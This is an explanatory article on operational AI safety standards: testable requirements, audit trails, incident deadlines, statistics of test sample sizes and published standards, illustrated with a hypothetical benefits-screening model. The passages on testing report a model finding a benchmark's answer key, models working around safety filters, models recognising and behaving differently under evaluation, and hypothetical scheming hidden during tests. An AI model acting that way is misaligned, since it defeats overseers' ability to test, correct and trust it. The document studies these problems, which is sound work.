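# Operational AI safety standards: testable requirements, audit trails, and incident severity classes with deadlines

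## What are operational safety standards, and what does accountability require?

An operational safety standard is a written set of requirements for how an organisation builds, runs and monitors an AI system. Each requirement is listed with the evidence that would show whether the organisation met it and the name of someone responsible. A full standard also includes an audit trail, which is a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the system did, and severity classes, which determine who must act after a failure and how fast. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have put parts of this into law for some AI systems. Standards bodies have published other parts, and some companies have written their own. The aim is to let someone who did not help build a system check the claim that it is safe.

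A hypothetical case shows what the parts are for. A public agency uses a model bought from a software company to screen 600 benefit claims an hour. One Monday the company installs an update, and the model starts treating a valid new type of income statement as missing. It wrongly refuses 5% of claims, which is 30 an hour, 240 in an eight-hour day and 1,200 by Friday evening.

Complaints reach the agency on Wednesday. If nobody set a limit on wrongful refusals and tested the model against it, the manager can see that refusals have risen but cannot tell whether the model is faulty or the week's claims were weak. If the system stored only outcomes, the agency cannot identify the people it wrongly refused or show that the trouble began with Monday's update. Without severity classes, the complaints join the same queue as reports of slow web pages, and no rule requires staff to send them to someone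 with the authority to switch the model off. Without a deadline, the agency breaks no rule by continuing to refuse claims while its lawyers talk to the software company.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a similar case in Australia, though the software used fixed rules and no learned model. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of job seekers who persistently missed their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that an official had to consider each person's circumstances first. The computer system kept cancelling payments automatically, and 964 people each lost four weeks of support. Outside exceptional cases, the payment was between A$715.10 and A$836.50 a fortnight, below the estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

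Errors of this type are hard to detect from inside an organisation. The US Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* examined automated decisions on survivors' death benefits from September 2023 to August 2024. It found that at least 2% contained legal errors and that their quality review was less rigorous than the one for traditional claims. Gules-Guctas's *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* analysed 71 US court dockets and traced wrong outcomes to the step where officials and programmers turn a statute into code. Court dockets contain only contested cases, so they are better evidence of how such systems fail than of how often.

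### Accountability as a relation

People often use "accountable" as a word of praise. Mark Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this sense, accountability as a virtue of good officials, from accountability as a mechanism through which one party can hold another to account. A standard can build only the mechanism. Under the usual definition, from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body or a superior.

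Scholars have disagreed about whether the last element belongs in the definition, with some holding that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who include it, because the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanction" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without the power to punish anyone. The Ombudsman in the Australian case likewise could only make recommendations, but the department accepted all of them and began to arrange compensation.

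Openness alone does not provide accountability, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, sued the government for information about a Medicare programme that uses AI to evaluate treatment approval requests. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages of records. Earlier records had shown delays and denials of care. A forum could use the new pages as evidence, but EFF itself has no power to make the programme's managers justify a denial. A court or Congress would have to do that.

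When the benefits model makes a decision, the actors are the agency, the software company and the officials in both, because the model itself cannot be held to account. It may well produce a fluent account of a refusal, but nobody can fine or dismiss it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds that in too many cases people cannot question an AI, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. A refused claimant mostly gets that place through an appeal, which is hard to argue without knowing why the model refused.

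### Six links from a requirement to a consequence

Bovens's relation implies that four things must exist before anyone can use it. The forum needs a requirement to judge against and evidence to establish the facts. A named owner must have the duty to explain, and the judgement must have a consequence. Other accounts of accountability contain much the same parts. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists an actor, a forum, standards, a process of explanation and implications, and treats the relation as broken if any of the five is absent. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves establishing facts, applying standards to conduct and being able to impose sanctions.

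None of these lists includes a deadline. In this literature, accountability mainly means that the actor answers after the fact. At 600 decisions an hour, thousands of people may be affected before then. Operational standards therefore add a trigger, which turns an observation into an event somebody must handle, and a deadline for handling it. For the benefits agency, the whole chain might look like this, with invented figures.

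| Link | What the agency writes down |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The model refuses no more than 1 in 100 valid claims, measured daily on a random sample that caseworkers decide afresh |
| Evidence | For every claim, a record of the input, the model version, the output and the ground for refusal |
| Trigger | A sample above the limit, or ten similar complaints in a day, opens an incident with a severity class |
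| Deadline | Automatic refusals stop within four hours, and the oversight body hears within three days |
| Named owner | The head of claims orders the stop, or a named deputy in her absence |
| Consequence | The agency reopens the affected claims and pays arrears; the oversight body can suspend the model |

The Australian case shows that a wrong or missing requirement undermines every check that relies on it. The employment department, DEWR, tested its software against its own business rules before each release, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not be assured that these tests compared the system with the law. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, had a quality check designed to find decisions without legal support, but it would probably have missed the automated ones because staff assumed that the automation was lawful.

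Evidence was also lacking. Services Australia asked about the change of wording in April 2021 and described a meeting on it as "critically important", but could not later produce a record of what it considered or concluded. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that the deciding authority should make its record when it decides, because a reader cannot tell an accurate later account from a rationalisation. Access to evidence also seems to matter for redress, though the pattern is inconsistent. In a table of contested benefits systems, *Beyond Explanation* (2026) reports that a case over Michigan's automated unemployment system succeeded with full access, while a challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system failed with none. But California reversed mass lockouts of unemployment claimants even though no access was granted.

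No trigger fired inside either Australian agency during the 17 months or so that the fault ran, until outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. Software alarms alone would not have been enough, so complaints have to count as triggers too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

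DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for legal advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations only in July, almost ten months after the first warning. After the pause, another 45 people's payments were cancelled automatically under a different section of the same Act. The Ombudsman's office heard nothing until late November. The Ombudsman judged that DEWR had in effect passed the risk to the job seekers. With a fixed deadline, anyone could have established that DEWR was late by comparing dates, without relying on an investigator's judgement. At the invented agency, 30 wrong refusals an hour would add up to roughly 50,000 over ten months.

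The lack of an owner explains much of how the fault got in. DEWR's policy team thought the legal team understood how the automation worked, the legal team thought the policy team understood what the new wording implied, and neither checked. Bovens calls this general problem "many hands", in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders can't tell whom to ask. Some of the problem remained after the investigation. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) describes some of the recommendations as a responsibility that the department shares with Services Australia, which will work only if each half has a named owner.

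Even a legal duty can go unmet when there are no consequences for ignoring it. The 2022 amendments also obliged DEWR's Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted that, more than three years later, the Secretary had still not done so. When there are consequences, they can be very large. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over the wrongful treatment of families who received childcare benefits.

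### Principles, requirements and the other terms

"Be fair" is a principle, and two honest assessors who both believe in it can disagree about whether a benefits agency has followed it. "Refuse no more than 1 in 100 valid claims, on a daily random sample" is an operational requirement, because the same assessors, given the same sample, should reach the same answer. But this requirement covers only part of fairness, since the agency could stay under the limit while nearly all of its wrongful refusals fall on disabled claimants. A single principle therefore usually needs several requirements, and it remains useful for cases that none of them cover.

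A standard, a law and a voluntary commitment may set the same requirement but differ in what obliges an organisation to meet it. An organisation adopts a standard by choice, or because a customer or a statute demands it. A law binds the organisation whether or not it agrees. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, such as the agreement six AI companies made with the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, while the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) points to a moral obligation. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, so a promise can create some accountability, provided that a specific forum can question the company about it.

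A control is a measure an organisation puts in place to meet a requirement, such as the daily sample or the switch that stops automatic refusals. In an audit, people who did not do the work examine the evidence to see whether the controls exist and function. Conformity assessment is the wider process of deciding whether a system or organisation meets a standard. An organisation may carry it out itself or bring in an outside body.

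Definitions of "incident" vary, and the choice of definition determines which events trigger a legal deadline. In the narrow usage, an incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure caused harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The 1,200 refusals are an incident under this usage. If a tester had caught the faulty update after it went live but before any claim came in, that would have been a near miss. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both. Sidhu and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, define the term by harm that has occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts near-harm. California's law covers some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving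 its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

After an incident, the agency has a response time for internal actions, such as stopping the refusals, and a reporting deadline for telling an authority, the claimants or the public.

The company that made the benefits model is its developer, which EU law calls the provider, and the agency that uses it is the deployer. One organisation can be both. When they are separate, both are needed to explain the failure, because the developer knows what Monday's update changed and the deployer knows which claimants it hurt. Some duties fall only on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

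### Where the parts came from

Most of these ideas came from other fields. The practice of writing down a process and keeping proof that people follow it comes from quality management, which developed in manufacturing and became an international standard, ISO 9001, in 1987. Incident reporting, including reports of near misses, comes from aviation and medicine. The US aviation regulator alone runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of employees, from pilots to technicians. Severity classes with short response times come mainly from software operations, where on-call engineers rank outages so that the worst get an immediate response, even at night. Some of these borrowed practices conflict. Wei and Heim, who compared nine safety-critical US industries, report that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because staff who expect a fine have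 a reason to keep quiet. They suggest that regulators may need separate channels for the two purposes. The benefits agency, for example, could let caseworkers report odd refusals without fear of blame through one channel and let claimants trigger an audit through another.

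## What makes a safety requirement testable?

Two assessors could disagree on whether the benefits agency has met its limit of 1 wrongful refusal in 100 valid claims, because the wording is not exact enough. One might count refusals that a caseworker corrected the same afternoon while the other leaves them out, or one might test last month's model. To prevent such disagreements, a testable requirement specifies eight things: the system and version, the operating conditions, the quantity to measure, the threshold, the test method, the sample, how often to repeat the test, and what happens on failure.

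The table rewrites three vague requirements in this form, with invented figures. The middle column is about a chatbot that answers claimants' questions.

| Part | "The model must screen claims accurately" | "The chatbot must protect privacy" | "Humans must stay in control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Screening model with its prompts, rules and filters, as of a stated date | Chatbot with its access to claim files, as of a stated date | Screening model and the switch that stops automatic refusals |
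| Operating conditions | All regions and all accepted document types | Any member of the public, including hostile ones | Any hour when the model runs, with the usual staff on duty |
| Quantity | Wrongful refusals divided by valid claims, including refusals that staff later correct | Disclosures of another claimant's data | Minutes from the order to the last automatic refusal |
| Threshold | 1 in 100 | Zero | 10 minutes |
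| Method | Two caseworkers decide each claim without seeing the model's answer, and a third settles disagreements | Outside testers try to extract fake records that the agency has planted | Unannounced drill, timed from the system's log |
| Sample | 300 valid claims, drawn at random from the day's decisions | Five testers with 40 hours each | One drill at a random hour |
| Repetition | Daily, and on stored claims before each update | Quarterly, and before each update | Monthly |
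| On failure | An incident opens and automatic refusals stop within four hours | The chatbot loses access to claim files | Caseworkers confirm every refusal by hand until a drill succeeds |

The version has to cover the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but different safeguards, and notes which one each test used. When a safety filter in Fable 5.1 is triggered, a less capable model can take over the conversation. With this fallback on, Anthropic measured slightly worse behaviour on several scores, which a test of the main model alone would have missed.

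The quantity to be measured is often the weakest part of a requirement. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for language models. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". The agency's quantity is easier to define because "valid claim" has a legal meaning, but its caseworkers also make mistakes. If they misjudge 2% of claims, they cannot verify a limit of 1 in 1,000. The same problem arises when a second AI model does the scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, therefore tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

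Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents an organisation from choosing one that its system happens to meet. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets performance levels in advance, but the final decision on whether a model has reached a danger threshold also reflects "a holistic judgment". One of its risk tiers depends on whether a model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", and assessors could easily disagree about what counts as "substantial". Such judgement can account for unforeseen evidence, but an outsider cannot check it by comparing two numbers.

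A requirement also needs a rule for unclear results. Anthropic classed one test of political influence campaigns as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. The agency could likewise count a missed daily sample as a failure.

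### Process, performance and outcomes

Process requirements oblige an organisation to do something, such as retest the model after every update. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, contains many of them. Auditors confirm that policies exist and have formal sign-off, check the date of the last review, and verify that a sample of models went through adversarial testing before release. Two auditors will usually agree on whether a document has a signature and a date. But these checks can prove only that the organisation did the work. A company could pass by running an easy test every time, or by filing a bad result and releasing the model anyway. The guidelines address the latter by having auditors ensure that findings are "properly mitigated", but "properly" is again a matter of opinion.

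Performance requirements, such as the 1-in-100 rule, limit what the system does under test. A pass is evidence about the failure rate under the test conditions. An organisation can game the test by choosing easy cases, by running it several times and reporting the best run, or by training the model on similar questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a European Commission review that lists misaligned incentives and the risk of gaming among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks. Sometimes the model itself games the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt et al., 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified its questions as coming from a web-research benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

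Outcome requirements limit the harm in actual use, for example that no more than 50 claimants a month lose money through a wrongful refusal. They are closest to what the public cares about and cover failures that no tester anticipated. But a breach can be detected only after the harm has happened, and a low count may only mean that the organisation is bad at finding cases. The agency could meet its limit by making appeals harder. Even an honest count can be too low. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but this figure covers only the cases that the monitoring caught.

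An organisation can satisfy one kind of requirement and badly fail another. The Australian employment department, for example, tested every release and still cancelled payments unlawfully. A monthly count of cancellations a lawyer had found unlawful would have been cruder than the release tests but probably more useful.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that the agency tightens its limit to 1 in 1,000 and wants to show, before release, that an updated model meets it. If the model's true failure rate is p, it passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that is too error-prone can therefore get a clean result by luck. To keep the chance of this at 5% or less, the agency needs

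(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 100 takes 299. For a limit of p, the number is roughly 3/p. "95% confidence" means that a model whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass no more than 5 times in 100. The probability that a particular model is good enough also depends on what the agency knew beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

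The same formula shows that a few error-free trials are weak evidence of a low error rate. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation tool made no false detections in 20 trials, so its true error rate could still be as high as 13.9%. The tool passed because this was below the 20% tolerance the study had set in advance.

If the agency allows one failure, it has to add the probability of exactly one:

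(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

For 1 in 1,000, this takes about 4,740 tests. The agency must choose between the two plans before it starts. If it runs 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 4,740, a model exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Requiring zero failures can also reject models that meet the standard. A model that fails once in 2,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000. A larger sample with a few permitted failures costs more to run but rejects fewer models that meet the standard.

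The daily sample of 300 claims is instead meant to raise an alarm when the original limit of 1 in 100 is breached. That limit allows three wrongful refusals in the sample. The faulty update from the previous section wrongly refused 5% of claims, which would produce about 15 in the sample, so the agency would almost certainly know by Monday evening. A smaller fault is easier to miss. At a true rate of 2%, the sample stays within the limit on about 15% of days. Even a model with an acceptable rate of 0.5% sets off a false alarm about one day in 15, and the agency has to plan for this if it wants staff to keep taking alarms seriously.

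At 600 decisions an hour, a system that passes a test at 1 in 1,000 could still make about 14 errors a day if it runs around the clock, or about five in an eight-hour day. The eight-hour figure adds up to 1,200 people over 250 working days, as many as the faulty update refused in its one week. To show with the same confidence that a round-the-clock system makes less than one such error a day, the agency would need about 43,000 clean tests. Whether 14 a day is acceptable depends on how much a wrongful refusal harms the claimant and how quickly the agency corrects it.

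Testing for rare and very serious harms can require an impractical number of tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift an assessor's belief between a given harm rate and half that rate. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, a small change. Even 100,000 clean tests cannot halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur found eight existing test suites adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Benchmarks are still useful for common harms, since at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure.

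### When a clean result misleads

This arithmetic assumes that the test cases are independent random draws from the cases the system will handle in use, and that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. If that is wrong, running more tests gives a more precise estimate of something other than the system's behavior in use.

Test cases often differ from real use. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 12% relied solely on easily available datasets. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

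One remedy is to replay real cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased OpenAI model write a new one. They compared the rate of bad answers with the rate after the model's release. Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for one type, it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers when the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. They add that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million.

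The benefits agency could run last month's claims through each update before installing it. This would catch most faults, but might miss the one in the example, where the model failed on a new type of income statement that last month's claims may not have included. The agency would have to add such statements to the test by hand.

Hostile users deliberately violate the assumption of random draws. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that someone trying to misuse a chatbot changes the prompt after each refusal. Even if attackers learned nothing from their attempts, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would give them a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. The privacy requirement in the table therefore specifies how much effort the testers put in, and a pass means only that these testers failed within 200 hours. The strength of that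 evidence depends heavily on their skill. In an illustration by Kaur, a test that exposes 90% of unsafe models but also flags 10% of safe ones yields as much evidence from one clean run as about 4,400 passive prompts. If the test flags safe and unsafe models equally often, a clean run provides no evidence, however high the attack success rate. Published attack success rates do not distinguish between these two kinds of test.

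Failures also tend to come in clusters. If testers write 100 claims and reword each one 30 times, they have 3,000 tests, but a model that misreads one version of a claim will often misread the other 29, so the evidence may be closer to that from 100 tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty from whole groups of related tasks instead of single answers. Repeating a prompt is still worthwhile because models answer inconsistently. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run disagreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts. Three runs raised agreement to 95%.

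A low overall failure rate can hide failures concentrated in one group. If 1 claim in 1,000 comes with a certain foreign pension statement and the model wrongly refuses them all, the overall rate is still only about 1 in 1,000. Setting a separate limit for each group that matters fixes this, but each limit needs its own sample. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 for ten groups takes 299 tests without a failure per group, or 2,990 in total, and some groups may not have 299 claimants.

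Strictly, a test result applies only to the version that the agency tested, so each update calls for a new test. Behaviour can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical type of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain part of this. This is a good reason to continue the daily sample even when nobody has announced an update.

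If test questions were in the training data, the model may be repeating remembered answers. This risk is common, since 38% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues reused material from older benchmarks or human exams. Evaluators can keep their questions secret to reduce this risk. The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which the US standards institute NIST launched in July 2026, tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. However, it is voluntary, and its first three tasks are all image analysis. Outsiders also cannot inspect hidden questions for errors or bias.

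The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work as tests or real use, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When the institute asked afterwards, the newer model identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for the older one, but it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11% for the older one.

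Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one team found little effect on benchmark answers in open-weight models, another found that awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and a third found that thoughts about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour. The effect probably varies with the model and the behaviour. A large effect can change whether a model passes a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model that schemes in 5% of test cases, under a limit of 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. Testing more cases would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not correct for this suppression.

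They propose giving the model the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and narrowing the safety claim according to the difference. This doesn't work for tasks that exist only as tests. Another idea is to look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to print a special symbol whenever it took a prompt for a test, so they could check the detectors against it. None of the three families of detection methods found the recognition reliably, even though the model was relying on fairly obvious cues. Replay makes recognition less of a problem, since GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones.

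The agency's daily sample avoids the problem. The model has already decided each claim before anyone picks it for checking, so there is no test to recognise, and a claim that arrived that morning cannot have been in the training data. But the sample finds a fault only after it has reached claimants. On the Monday of the faulty update, the model would have wrongly refused 240 people by the time the caseworkers finished counting.

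## Which AI safety standards exist, and how testable are they?

The benefits agency or its software supplier could adopt a published standard instead of writing its own requirements. Most would require them to set a limit on errors, test the model against it and keep the results, but very few specify the limit. Two assessors will therefore often agree that an organisation has met a standard but disagree about whether its AI system is safe.

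### Management systems

In 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation managing AI sets policies, assigns responsibilities, handles risks and corrects its mistakes. One of its controls requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system, and to specify criteria for using those measures. Assessors would agree on whether the document exists and contains criteria. But the standard contains no figures, so they would have little ground to object if an agency set its limit at 1 wrongful refusal in 10 instead of 1 in 100. An organisation can also leave out a control if it justifies this in writing.

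An organisation can check itself against ISO/IEC 42001 or pay a certification body to do it. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including how well their auditors must understand AI. It should make audits by different certifiers more consistent, but the auditors still work with criteria that the audited organisation wrote.

More exact standards are being developed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, lists 44 published ISO/IEC standards on AI and 48 in development. Those in development include a series on testing AI and a standard for measuring the performance of classification systems, the kind of system the agency uses.

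The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023, is looser than ISO/IEC 42001. It lists desirable outcomes that organisations may use as they like, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. One outcome is that the organisation has shown that a system is safe before deploying it, that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. Each organisation sets its own tolerance, and assessors can check the remaining risk against it only if it is specific, such as "1 in 100" rather than "low".

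### The European standards

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Two assessors could easily disagree about what level is appropriate for a high-risk system such as one that a public authority uses to decide who is eligible for benefits. The Act does require the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so the authority can at least compare the system's performance with the provider's own figure.

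Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the rest. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the provider meets the corresponding part of the Act unless evidence shows otherwise.

So far there is one, EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17 of the EU AI Act. That article requires a provider to have written procedures for testing a system before,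 during and after development, and to state how often it tests. Assessors would agree on whether the procedures and frequency are written down but, as with ISO/IEC 42001, could disagree about whether the tests are any good.

EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 in where its goals come from. In the October 2025 draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), "quality" can be understood as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers, so a supplier with perfect records and an inaccurate model would fall short. But the draft defines "effectiveness" as the extent to which an organisation carries out its plans and achieves the planned results, so a supplier with modest plans could be fully effective. Until other standards define "appropriate" accuracy, assessors have little to measure those plans against.

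Those other standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. It reports that all the standards except EN 18286 were still in development in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft has also gone to them for comment, according to CEN's *prEN 18282*. The Luxembourg data sheet also lists drafts on logging, human oversight, bias, datasets and conformity assessment.

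To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if national members approve it at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. If the vote is skipped, any comments would have to wait for the next version. Even if a national body objected that a requirement was too vague to test, providers would have to work with that wording until then.

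The public has limited access to the EU's AI standards and to the process of developing them. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission for more openness about that process. The finished standards also cost money, so a claimant who wanted to know whether the agency's supplier had followed EN 18286 would first have to buy a copy.

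### Do management standards certify paperwork?

The software supplier in the example could have held a valid certificate on the Monday when it installed the faulty update. Critics say management standards certify paperwork. The international rules for certifiers partly support this criticism, since they forbid a company to use its certificate in a way that suggests its product has passed a test.

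Defenders reply that the paperwork describes real activities that an auditor can check. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* argues that EN 18286 translates legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified", and notes that ANEC, a European consumer organisation, helped to write it and pressed for clear requirements. Two other arguments support the defenders. First, no single error limit would suit both a benefits model and a tumour detector, so a standard for every sector can only require each provider to set its own. Second, a test result covers one version of a system, whereas a management system should make the provider test the next version too. The EN 18286 draft has separate clauses on changes to AI systems, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

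The reply is good if the supplier's own procedures are exact. If they required a test of every update on each accepted type of income statement, an auditor who compared them with the release records would see that the supplier had skipped the test for the new type. But if they required only "suitable testing", the auditor might accept a signed report. Even with exact procedures, an annual audit would probably come months after claimants had lost their money. A certificate is therefore fair evidence that a supplier has a system for finding faults, but weak evidence of how many faults remain. The agency would do well to ask for the supplier's procedures and test results too. Determining whether certified organisations cause less harm requires empirical evidence beyond the wording of a standard.

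### Control catalogues

A control catalogue breaks good practice down into many small measures. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix comes with instructions for auditors, but its controls vary widely in testability. One requires a company to undergo independent audits "at least annually". Auditors would rarely disagree about that, because they can check the dates on the audit reports. Another reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents" (AI systems that act on their own, for example by running commands). One auditor might accept a model that usually refuses dangerous commands, while another might insist on a barrier outside the model that blocks them.

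The instructions only partly close this gap. For the control on agents, auditors determine whether the model can plan actions or call other software, examine its refusals and output filters, and review the documents that describe its limits, but the instructions give them no pass mark. A control on security metrics likewise lets the company choose the metrics, though auditors confirm that it uses them when deciding whether to release or withdraw a model. The Cloud Security Alliance expects auditors to use professional judgement throughout, partly because the technology changes quickly.

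Some of the instructions are stricter than anything in the management standards. Before choosing a sample of models to examine, auditors obtain a complete list of the models the company developed or changed and compare it with training-job logs and deployment systems. This would make it hard for a company to hide an untested model by leaving it off the list.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that combines controls with regular tests. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification to insurance. The standard requires outside experts to test an agent for harmful outputs at least every three months. Assessors would agree on whether the tests took place, who ran them and what they found. But each company must define the categories of harmful output for its own product, so two companies can pass with different lists of categories.

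### Benchmarks and safety cases

AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, has the most exact requirement of the standards here. Its first version tests a chatbot with about 12,000 hidden prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Other AI models judge whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules. A chatbot earns the top grade, "Excellent", if fewer than 0.1% of its answers violate them, so anyone with the same scores would award the same grade.

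The grade is a less certain measure of the chatbot's true violation rate. With 12,000 prompts, the limit allows 11 violations, and a chatbot whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would stay within it about 46% of the time. MLCommons would have to allow no more than six violations to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. The middle grades measure whether a chatbot is better or worse than reference models, which may themselves be good or bad. The benchmark would be useful for the chatbot that answers claimants' questions, but the hazards it covers do not include the wrongful refusal of a benefit.

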